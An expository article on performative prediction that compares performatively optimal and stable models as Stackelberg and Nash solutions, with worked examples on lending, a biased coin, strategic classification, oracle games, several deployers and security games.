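# Stackelberg commitment and Nash best response as solutions for models that change their own data

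## Models that change their own data, and the games used to describe them

A predictive model learns from past cases, and people then act on its predictions. Sometimes those actions change future cases, so the choice of model partly determines the data later used to evaluate it. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I promise", which perform an act instead of describing one.

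A model that changes its own data can be chosen in two ways. One is to find the model that best fits the current data. The other is to predict the data each candidate would produce and choose the one that does best on its own data. These methods can lead to different models. In game theory, the first corresponds to a Nash solution, a best response to existing behaviour, and the second to a Stackelberg solution, a commitment chosen by taking the reaction to it into account. Decision theorists' dispute over whether to judge single acts or whole policies looks similar, though it is less clear that the two distinctions are the same.

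The standard example is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe how the bank charges applicants with high risk scores a higher interest rate, which makes their loans harder to repay and default more likely. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the bank might fix this by predicting default at each given interest rate. They think a second reaction is harder to fix: customers who know about the score may change their payment patterns to improve it, so the correlations in the old records no longer hold. The bank's data can also shift without any borrower changing. In the stylised lending market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), safer borrowers are quicker to walk away from an expensive loan, so higher rates leave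 the bank with a riskier pool, although the chance of default at any given risk score stays the same.

In *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in which a Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to different interest rates and minimum payments for 26 months. Cutting the annual rate from 45 to 15 per cent lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19 per cent. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a fall of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on the newest borrowers, and losing a formal job raised default about seven times as much as the full rate cut lowered it. The loop from score to rate to default is therefore real, but it was weak in this population. The experiment can't be used to estimate the other two reactions, because the participants already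 held the card and the bank set their rates at random, so they had no score to game.

Reactions to a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a high predicted risk of hospital readmission triggers preventive care meant to stop the readmission. When the care works, the prediction looks wrong if it is judged only by whether the patient was readmitted.

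### Loss, risk and the distribution map

Let θ be the parameters of a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and let z be a single case. For the bank, a case is a customer's financial details and whether the customer repaid or defaulted. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on case z. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that cases come from one fixed probability distribution and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on it.

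Perdomo and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed distribution. In its place they put a distribution map, D(θ), the rule that gives the distribution of cases that appears once someone deploys model θ. The expected loss of a model on the data its own deployment produces is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ enters twice, once through the loss and once through the data. To pull these apart we need a second quantity, the decoupled risk, which is the expected loss of model b on the data that come from deploying model a:

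J(a, b) = E[ℓ(z; b)], with z drawn from D(a).

It follows that PR(θ) = J(θ, θ).

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the bank assigns everyone in a certain group the same default probability θ, and the share who actually default is 0.10 + 0.5θ, because a higher score means a higher interest rate. The loss is the squared error, which is (1 − θ)² for a customer who defaults and θ² for one who repays. The bank starts with θ = 0.10. Fifteen per cent of the group default, and the performative risk is 0.15 × 0.81 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.13. On these records, a score of 0.15 would have had a lower average loss, J(0.10, 0.15) = 0.1275. But when the bank deploys 0.15, interest rates go up, 17.5 per cent of customers default, and the performative risk rises to 0.145.

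Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the earlier paper, split the change into the same two parts. They use "learning" for fitting current data better and "steering" for moving the data somewhere else. In the example, learning lowered the loss by 0.0025, and steering raised it by 0.0175 because default rates nearer to one half are harder to predict. A bank that understood its own influence could steer the data to lower the loss. With this map the performative risk is 0.10 + 0.3θ, so the performative optimum is θ = 0, which predicts no defaults even though a tenth of customers default. If the bank instead keeps refitting, its score approaches the performatively stable model, θ = 0.20, where 20 per cent default as predicted and the performative risk is 0.16.

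A forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast must come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. When both are single numbers between 0 and 1, a graph of the outcome against the forecast proves this, because a continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. In the bank's case, the curve meets the diagonal at 0.20.

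The distribution map assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it, regardless of what the bank deployed before. This doesn't fit customers with long memories. The map also doesn't specify how the reaction comes about, so gaming, hardship and departing customers all go into one function. Perdomo and colleagues expect that the person choosing the model will generally not know the map. One can define performative risk for every θ but observe it only for models that somebody has tried.

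### A game with and without commitment

The difference between responding to another player's reaction and causing it is easiest to see in a game with two players who have two options each. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that the two players choose at the same time. Top gives the leader one unit more than Bottom whether the follower plays Left (2 against 1) or Right (4 against 3), so Top is dominant. The follower therefore expects Top and plays Left, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The leader gets 2.

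Left is the follower's best response to Top, meaning that no other choice gives the follower a higher payoff while Top stays fixed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Top and Left form the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

Now suppose the leader chooses a row first, and the follower sees the choice and knows it can't be changed. The follower still plays Left if the leader chose Top, but if the leader chose Bottom, the follower gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the leader gets 3. The leader gains one unit by committing to Bottom, even though Bottom is worse for it in both columns, because its choice of row now determines the follower's choice of column. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's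 best commitment and the follower's best response to it.

The leader can do better still by committing to a lottery over the rows. Suppose it commits to playing Bottom with probability p, and the follower learns p but not which row the lottery picks. The follower then gets 1 − p on average from Left and p from Right, so Right is the better reply once p exceeds one half. If the follower plays Right, the leader gets 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p on average, so it does best with the smallest p that still makes the follower choose Right. At p = 0.51 the leader gets 3.49. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.5 if the follower chooses Right but only 1.5 if it chooses Left.

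Theorists usually handle such ties with the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which an indifferent follower chooses the action that is best for the leader. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) studies this equilibrium. The assumption makes little difference to the leader's payoff, since the leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes without it by making Bottom slightly more likely in the lottery. The leader gains from the even lottery, but the follower gets only 0.5 on average, compared with 1 under both the Nash outcome and the plain commitment to Bottom.

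In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses a version of this game with all the leader's payoffs one unit lower to prevent two misunderstandings. First, merely announcing Bottom achieves nothing, because the leader would still gain a unit by switching to Top, and the follower, knowing this, plays Left. Second, committing to a lottery over the rows differs from randomly choosing one row and then committing to it. If the leader chooses the row first, the follower sees it before replying, so a fair coin gives the leader 2 half the time and 3 the other half. That averages 2.5, less than the 3 from committing to Bottom.

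In the bank example, the bank is the leader and its customers are the follower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the performative optimum as a Stackelberg equilibrium between whoever deploys the model and the population that responds. The distribution map replaces the follower's best response, but it doesn't require customers to act strategically. It also covers borrowers who default because the interest was too high, even though they aren't playing against the bank.

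The idea of a leader comes from the study of markets. In Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose their output simultaneously. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described competition in which one firm sets its output first and the others adjust to it. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined equilibrium in general terms. One list of strategies, one for each player, "counters" another if each player's strategy on the first list does as well as possible against the other players' strategies on the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided the players may randomise.

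In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied how hard it is to compute the best commitment, and found a fast method for two players. As Conitzer's later paper explains, the method takes each of the follower's options in turn, finds the leader's best lottery among those that make that option a best response, and keeps the best result. In the game above, Left is a best response only when p is at most one half, and the leader then gets at most 2. Right is a best response only when p is at least one half, and the leader then gets at most 3.5, so the even lottery is the best commitment. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is harder in general, and Conitzer reports no fast method for it.

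### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a philosophical case in which the reaction to a choice comes before the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both.

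| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, much as Top was better by one unit in each column of the leader's game. Two theories disagree about what the agent should do because they differ on how the columns enter the calculation.

Causal decision theory weights each possible state of the world by how probable it would be if the agent performed the act, counting only the act's causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot change a forecast that already exists, so the theory recommends taking both boxes.

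Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability conditional on the act, so it favors acts that are evidence of a good state, even if they don't cause that state. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends taking one box.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential calculation gives taking only the opaque box an expected value of $990,000 and taking both boxes $11,000. The causal calculation uses the agent's present probability q that the opaque box is full, which is the same for either choice. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

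## The two solutions defined

The two solutions differ in what may vary in the decoupled risk J(a, b), where a is the deployed model and b is the model under judgement. As Perdomo and colleagues define them, a model o is performatively optimal if

J(o, o) ≤ J(b, b) for every model b,

and a model s is performatively stable if

J(s, s) ≤ J(s, b) for every model b.

Finding an optimum means evaluating each candidate b on the data that b would produce, while testing whether a deployed model s is stable means evaluating every candidate on the data that s has already produced. Someone who deploys a stable model, collects the new data and refits has no reason to replace it.

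Kehrenberg and colleagues draw this as a landscape. One axis gives the deployed model, the other gives the model under judgement, and the height is the expected loss. The points where a model meets its own data form the diagonal, and the performative optimum is the lowest point on it. A stable model also lies on the diagonal, but what makes it stable is that it is the lowest point on the line where the deployed model stays the same and only the judged model varies. It follows that no stable model has a lower performative risk than the optimum. The optimum need not be the lowest point on its own line, though, so refitting can lead away from it. (Kehrenberg and colleagues write the judged model first and the deployed model second, the reverse of J.)

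Stability is much easier to check than optimality. It takes a single deployment to collect the data, refit, and see whether another model does better. Optimality can't be checked this way, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because it depends on how every other model would do on data nobody has seen yet.

A stable model may also not exist. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Refitting therefore gives 1 after a forecast below one half and 0 after any other forecast, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The proof that some forecast must come true required the outcome to vary continuously with the forecast, but here it drops from 1 to 0 without ever equaling the forecast. An optimum still exists at θ = 0.5, with a risk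 of 0.25.

Choosing the model at random can partly solve this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to probability distributions over models, with a tolerance for small improvements. In the jumping example, if the forecaster uses 0.5 half the time and 0.499 the other half, the outcome is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the average loss is 0.2505. No single forecast has a loss below 0.25 on that mixture of outcomes, so the distribution is stable to within 0.0005.

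### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two solutions with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is +1 or −1. A model with parameter θ forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin then lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The parameter μ measures how much the feature alone affects the probability of heads, and ε measures how much the forecast affects it.

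Suppose someone deploys model a, and write r = μ + εa for the tilt that results. The expected squared error of model b on these tosses has two parts. One is the randomness of the coin, 1/4 − r², which no forecast can remove. The other is the squared gap between forecast and truth, (b − r)². Their sum is

J(a, b) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εa)b + b².

The stable model comes from holding a fixed and minimising over b. The best forecast is then the mean outcome, b = μ + εa, and setting b equal to a gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimum comes from setting both a and b to θ before minimising. This gives the performative risk 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

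The results below use μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. The top row is the model that would be right if the forecast did not affect the coin.

| Model | θ | Forecast at X = 1 | Truth at X = 1 | Randomness of the coin | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction ignored | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

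The stable model predicts the actual probabilities of the coin it produces. The optimal model overstates the coin's bias by ten percentage points at X = 1, and by the same amount in the other direction at X = −1. This error adds 0.010 to the loss, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than 0.010. The bank's forecast of no defaults, when a tenth of its customers defaulted, worked the same way, except that it pushed the outcome towards 0.

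After deploying the optimum, θ = 0.4, the forecaster sees heads 80 per cent of the time at X = 1. On those records, θ = 0.3 would have had a lower loss, 0.160 instead of 0.170. But switching to 0.3 would reduce the share of heads to 77.5 per cent and raise the risk to 0.175, so the forecaster does better by keeping θ = 0.4.

Derivatives express the earlier split between learning and steering in a form that also applies to other problems. In the coin example, a small increase in θ changes the risk through the forecasts at a rate of 2θ − 2(μ + εθ), and through the data at a rate of −2εθ, which is the reaction term. At the stable model the first rate is zero and the reaction term is −0.133, so a slightly larger θ would lower the risk. At the optimum the two rates are 0.2 and −0.2, so they cancel.

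### Followers who are real people

Unlike in the coin example, the data in strategic classification come from people with aims of their own, so the performative optimum is literally a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use this to select students, but parents who heard of it could buy books without reading them.

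The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. Contestant represents all the applicants. After seeing f, Contestant chooses how to change each applicant's features from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is the average of f(y) − c(x, y) over all applicants. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants whom f classifies correctly according to their original features, so changing an applicant's features does not change their correct label.

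The link to the performative optimum takes four steps.

1. Once Jury has published f, Contestant moves each applicant from x to whichever y gives the highest f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so a rejected applicant moves only if some accepted position costs less than 2 to reach.
2. The altered features, together with the applicants' true classes, form the data that Jury meets after publishing f. This is the distribution map, D(f).
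3. Count a loss of 1 for each mistake. Jury's payoff is then 1 minus the average loss of f on D(f), which is 1 − PR(f).
4. Jury's best commitment is therefore the f with the lowest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues use the same steps with general utility and cost functions. In their credit simulation, applicants want a low predicted risk of default, θx, and changing a feature from x to x′ reduces their utility by (x′ − x)²/2ε. Their best response is x′ = x − εθ, so they change a feature more if it has more weight in the model or is easier to change. These changes don't affect whether they default.

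A made-up version of the school example illustrates both solutions. Before the school announces its rule, 100 families own 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 books, and the good students are the children of families that own at least 51 at that point. An extra book costs 0.1, so a family will buy up to 19 to get its child accepted. The school accepts every child whose family has at least t books.

With t = 51, which fits the original records perfectly, families with 32 to 50 books buy enough to reach the threshold, and the school wrongly accepts 19 children. With t = 70, only families who started with at least 51 books can afford to reach the threshold, so the school makes no mistakes. The performative optimum is therefore 70. Families buy 190 unread books in total under either rule, but at t = 70 the buyers are the parents of good students, who have to pay for places their children already deserved.

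The threshold of 51 isn't stable. Nineteen poor students and one good one now come from homes with exactly 51 books, and the school would make fewer mistakes on these data by rejecting all twenty. But every threshold from 60 to 70 is stable. At 60, ten good and ten poor students have exactly 60 books at home. The school wrongly accepts the ten poor students, and if it raised the threshold it would wrongly reject the ten good ones. It can't distinguish the two groups from the data, so a school that only refits has no reason to change the threshold. It can find out that 70 removes the mistakes only by considering what families would do under a threshold it hasn't tried.

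Hardt and colleagues also tested the idea on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They modelled the revenue spammers would lose by changing each attribute of a message. Their classifier beat a standard one that ignored gaming, even when this cost model was substantially wrong and spammers gamed only a little. The data predated the classifier, so the spammers' reactions to it were simulated with the cost model rather than observed.

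The game also assumes that applicants know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) instead studies applicants who have to estimate an unpublished classifier from examples. They may respond to a rule that differs from the one Jury chose, so the data Jury receives may not match the best response in step 1.

### A fictitious second player

Many performative prediction problems have no Contestant, such as when borrowers default because their interest rate was too high. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) keeps the Stackelberg reading by treating D(θ) as a best response under "some unspecified utility function". One can always invent a utility function that makes a given reaction the best one, so we learn little about the reaction from calling it a best response.

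*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) constructs a second player with an explicit payoff. An expert, human or machine, announces probabilities p for a set of outcomes. People react to the announcement, so the outcomes occur with probabilities f(p). The expert earns a score that depends on the forecast and the outcome, and S(p, q) is the average score of forecast p when the outcomes have probabilities q. The scoring rule is strictly proper, which means that when the outcomes have probabilities q, announcing q earns a higher average score than announcing anything else. Negative squared error is one such rule.

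In the oracle game, player 1 announces p and player 2 announces q. Player 1 receives S(p, q), so its best reply is to match player 2. Player 2 receives S(q, f(p)), so its best reply is to announce the true probabilities given p. Player 2 represents the world's reaction to p and need not be a real person.

If the two announce at the same time, each announcement in a Nash equilibrium is the best reply to the other, so q = f(p) and p = q. Therefore p = f(p), which means the forecast is accurate once people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is performatively stable, since no other forecast scores better on the outcomes that p produces. Conversely, if p is stable, then p and q = f(p) form a Nash equilibrium.

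Now suppose player 1 announces p first and player 2 hears it. Player 2's best reply is still f(p), and player 1 can work this out in advance, so player 1's payoff from announcing p is S(p, f(p)). The performative optimum is the p that maximizes this payoff. The two versions of the game have the same payoffs and differ only in timing.

For the coin at X = 1, timing affects whether player 1 has a reason to change its announcement. Suppose player 1 announces 0.90 and player 2 announces 0.80. With simultaneous play, this isn't an equilibrium, because player 1 would rather match the 0.80. Player 2 would then want to announce 0.775, and if they keep adjusting, their announcements approach 0.767, the stable forecast. With sequential play, player 1 has no such reason to move to 0.80, because player 2 would respond with 0.775 and player 1's expected squared error would rise from 0.170 to 0.175.

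Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example with several stable forecasts. A newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these forecasts will be accurate if the newspaper publishes it. All three are Nash equilibria of the oracle game, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. To minimise expected squared error, the newspaper should publish a different forecast, that a run is certain. A run then happens with probability 0.946, and the expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 at the stable forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9.

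The construction extends from probability forecasts to models in general. Player 1 chooses any model θ, and player 2 announces a distribution of cases. Player 1 incurs the expected loss of θ on the announced distribution, and player 2 receives a strictly proper score for matching D(θ). By the same reasoning, simultaneous play leads to stable models and sequential play to optimal ones. Oesterheld and colleagues connect the simultaneous version with causal decision theory, under which player 1 would treat q as not caused by its own announcement.

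A fictitious follower's payoff leaves out how the people involved fare. In the school example, Contestant's payoff records what the families gain and spend, whereas player 2's payoff records only how well player 2 predicts. Player 2 does better when a bank run is almost certain than when the chance is 60 per cent, regardless of how the depositors fare.

### Conflicting uses of "Nash equilibrium"

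The literature doesn't use the labels "Stackelberg" and "Nash" consistently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches the optimum with Stackelberg equilibrium and stability with Nash equilibrium, as the oracle game does. The survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) instead matches the optimum with Nash equilibrium. It describes the leader's best choice and the follower's reply, then states that neither has a reason to deviate "if no one else changes their action".

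Whether this is correct depends on what counts as the follower's action. If it is the single announcement 0.80, the statement is false, because player 1 would gain by moving from 0.90 to 0.80. But in a sequential game, the follower's strategy is a plan that gives a reply to everything the leader might do, so player 2's strategy is the whole function f. If f stays fixed and player 1 changes its announcement, player 2's reply changes too, and player 1 can't do better than 0.90. The optimum together with f is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game.

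Calling the optimum "the" Nash equilibrium is misleading, because the sequential game has others. Suppose player 2 plans to announce 0.767 whatever it hears. Player 1's best reply to this plan is to announce 0.767, and player 2's best reply to that announcement is also 0.767. This is therefore another Nash equilibrium, and it yields the stable forecast. The flaw in player 2's plan is that after hearing 0.90, it would do better to announce 0.80. The game of Top and Bottom has an equilibrium of the same kind, in which the follower plans to play Left in every case and the leader therefore plays Top.

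Game theorists exclude such plans by requiring a perfect equilibrium, in which the follower's plan is a best reply to every move the leader could make, including moves the leader never makes. Hardt and colleagues describe a Stackelberg equilibrium as "equivalently, a perfect equilibrium" of their game. The survey's statement would be right if it added the word "perfect".

Other papers add their own terms. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) study decisions that must satisfy a constraint with high probability, where the probabilities depend on the decision. They define a "performative solution" as the best decision among those that satisfy the constraint when the probabilities are held at the ones the solution itself produces. This is a stable solution, although the name might suggest the optimum.

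### Several deployers

Several models often shape the same data. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner et al., 2022) gives the example of navigation apps that forecast travel times. Drivers respond to the apps' forecasts, so the traffic on each road depends on the combined effect of all the apps. Each deployer i has its own model θᵢ, but its data depend on every deployer's model.

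Narang and colleagues define two solutions for this setting. In a Nash equilibrium, no deployer can lower its own performative risk by changing its model while the other models stay the same, taking into account that its data change with its model. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no deployer can lower its loss by changing its model if the data stay fixed at what the current models produce. With several deployers, "Nash equilibrium" therefore means the solution where each one anticipates its own effect on the data, whereas with a single deployer it usually means the solution that ignores this effect. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, note that with only one deployer, the Nash equilibrium becomes the performative optimum.

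The two usages differ over who counts as a player. The oracle game treats the data as the second player's choice, so a Nash equilibrium holds them fixed. Narang and colleagues count only the deployers as players and include the reaction of drivers or borrowers in each deployer's loss. A deployer in their Nash equilibrium therefore treats its competitors as fixed but accounts for the public's reaction, as a Stackelberg leader would. Narang and colleagues point out that the public may be playing a Stackelberg game against the deployers, which the distribution map does not model explicitly, and they leave the combined game to later work. The reaction term separates their two solutions, as it did for the coin. In a Nash equilibrium this term cancels the effect through the forecasts for every deployer, and in a stable equilibrium the effect through the forecasts is zero by itself.

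Narang and colleagues also use the term "Nash equilibrium" to describe retraining. In each round, the deployers hold the latest data fixed and play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, but the models they arrive at are generally not a Nash equilibrium of the full game. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) uses the older names, performative optimality and performative stability, in the setting with several agents.

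If two forecasters predict the same coin and its tilt is 0.2 + 0.125θ₁ + 0.125θ₂, together they have as much influence as the single forecaster had. In the stable equilibrium both use 0.267, with a risk of 0.179 each, as before. In the Nash equilibrium both use 0.32, with a risk of 0.173 each. At X = 1 they then forecast heads with probability 0.82, while the true probability is 0.78. If both used 0.40, each would have a risk of only 0.170, but this isn't an equilibrium because either one could lower its own risk to 0.167 by cutting back to 0.33 while the other kept exaggerating at 0.40.

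In this example, both forecasters do better in the Nash equilibrium than in the stable one. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two equilibria compare in general with the best outcome for all deployers together. The gap between the two equilibria shrinks as influence is spread over more forecasters. With ten forecasters sharing the same total influence, the Nash equilibrium is at 0.276, close to the stable 0.267. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a prediction market, the equilibrium forecast is likewise close to one that comes true when each trader supplies only a small part of the capital.

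## When the two solutions coincide and how far apart they can be

The coin's stable and optimal models differed because at the stable model the reaction term wasn't zero. The same test applies to any smooth problem. Suppose θ is a single number. Write J₁(a, b) for the rate at which the decoupled risk changes as the deployed model a changes, and J₂(a, b) for the rate at which it changes as the judged model b changes. A stable model s has the lowest loss on its own data, so if it lies inside the range of allowed models and not at an edge,

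J₂(s, s) = 0.

If the loss is convex in the model, meaning that its graph curves upwards, the converse also holds, as Anagnostides and colleagues prove: a model that meets this condition is stable. An optimum o minimises J(θ, θ), where a change in θ moves both arguments at once. An interior optimum therefore satisfies

J₁(o, o) + J₂(o, o) = 0.

An interior model can satisfy both the Stackelberg and Nash conditions only if the reaction term, J₁, is zero there. With several parameters, every component of J₁ must be zero.

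A zero reaction term doesn't guarantee that the two solutions agree, however. It makes the performative risk flat at the stable model, but a flat point can be a maximum. The solutions can also agree when the reaction term is not zero, if they lie at the edge of the allowed range. For example, if the coin's forecaster could not go above θ = 0.25, both solutions would be 0.25, because the learning and reaction terms would both push θ higher.

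Near a stable model, the distance to the optimum is roughly the size of the reaction term divided by the curvature (second derivative) of the performative risk. For the coin, this formula is exact and gives a distance of 0.133 / 1 = 0.133. A wide gap can therefore come from a strong reaction or from a nearly flat performative risk.

### Reactions that leave no gap

The two solutions coincide most simply when the distribution map gives the same data for every model. J(a, b) then doesn't depend on a, so the reaction term is zero everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues note that both solutions equal the ordinary supervised-learning solution in this case.

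The solutions can also agree when the data react strongly, as long as the reaction doesn't make outcomes easier or harder to predict. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, describe a stylised election in which forecasting a large margin discourages people from voting. In a simplified version, suppose that a forecast of θ points produces an average margin of 9 − 0.5θ points, with random variation around it whose variance is always 4. The expected squared error is

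J(a, b) = 4 + (9 − 0.5a − b)².

A forecast of 6 produces an average margin of 6, so it is stable. It is also the optimum, because its risk of 4 comes entirely from random variation that no forecast can remove.

The two solutions also agree when the follower gains exactly what the leader loses. Suppose an opponent chooses the data q to make the model's loss as high as possible. A saddle point is a pair q\*, b\* in which q\* is the worst data for b\* and b\* is the best model for q\*. This is a Nash equilibrium by definition, and b\* is also the best commitment. Any other model b has a worst-case loss at least as high as its loss on q\*, which is at least as high as the loss of b\* on q\*, and that is the worst-case loss of b\*. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions always agree in finite two-player zero-sum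 games if the players may randomise.

The earlier example of an outcome that jumps has an optimum but no stable model. The outcome is 1 after a forecast below one half and 0 otherwise, which is always what an opponent in a zero-sum game would choose to maximise the error. The optimum is therefore the forecast with the smallest worst-case error, 0.5. At the game's saddle point, the opponent responds to 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, which makes 0.5 the best forecast. But the distribution map always gives 0 after a forecast of 0.5, so 0 would have been a better forecast of that outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the range of models is closed and bounded, and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. The jump violates the last condition. Randomising over forecasts avoids the need for this condition, and in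 this example the mixture constructed in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* concentrates increasingly around 0.5, so it also approaches the optimum. Stable mixtures aren't optimal in general. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that for convex losses some mixture is stable to within any positive tolerance, though there may be no exactly stable mixture. For one non-convex loss, every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4.

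Even when leader and follower want the same thing, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions can differ. The outcome that is best for both is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player can improve on it, and the leader can reach it by committing to its part. But there may also be a worse equilibrium. Suppose an app predicts which of two station exits a group of friends will use, and the friends want to meet wherever the app predicts. If it predicts the north exit, everyone goes there. The south exit is harder to find, so if the app predicts south, one friend in ten ends up at the north exit by mistake. Predicting north therefore has a risk of 0 and predicting south a risk of 0.1. Both predictions are stable, even the worse one, because once nine friends in ten go south, a prediction of north would be wrong nine times in ten. A leader that anticipates the friends' reaction predicts north, but a model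 that only refits to current data may keep predicting south. Two copies of one agent with a common goal could get stuck in the same way.

### Security games

The police at Los Angeles airport have used a system called ARMOR, which computes a Stackelberg lottery over checkpoints and dog patrols. Its model assumes that attackers watch the patrols and learn the probabilities before they choose a target. Some attackers may not do this, and the police can't always tell whether an attacker has. Korzhyk and colleagues asked when the same lottery would also be right against an attacker who hasn't watched.

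In the game that Korzhyk and colleagues study, a defender assigns patrols to targets and an attacker chooses one target. Covering a target makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the two may value the targets differently, so the game need not be zero-sum. A schedule is a set of targets that one patrol can cover, such as an air marshal's outward and return flights. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if every subset of a schedule is also a possible schedule, then every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy.

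The proof has two steps. First, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. Coverage always helps one side and hurts the other, so rescaling the attacker's probabilities turns any equilibrium into an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with the same defender strategy. Second, suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then give slightly more coverage to all the targets the attacker likes best, adjusted so that they remain the attacker's favourites. The attacker would still choose one of them, and the defender would do better than before, so the original strategy can't have been the best commitment. This adjustment requires the condition on schedules, because the defender must be able to reduce the coverage of one target without changing the others.

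Korzhyk and colleagues also give an example where the condition fails. A single patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Each cell gives the payoff if the attacked target is covered, followed by the payoff if it is uncovered.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 |
| **Attacker** | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 |

The attacker never chooses targets 3 or 4, since target 1 is worth more to it even when covered. If the players choose simultaneously, the defender therefore always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. The defender does better by committing to cover targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 3 and 4 the other half, even though nobody will attack 3 or 4. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, it chooses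 target 1 and the defender gets 9.5.

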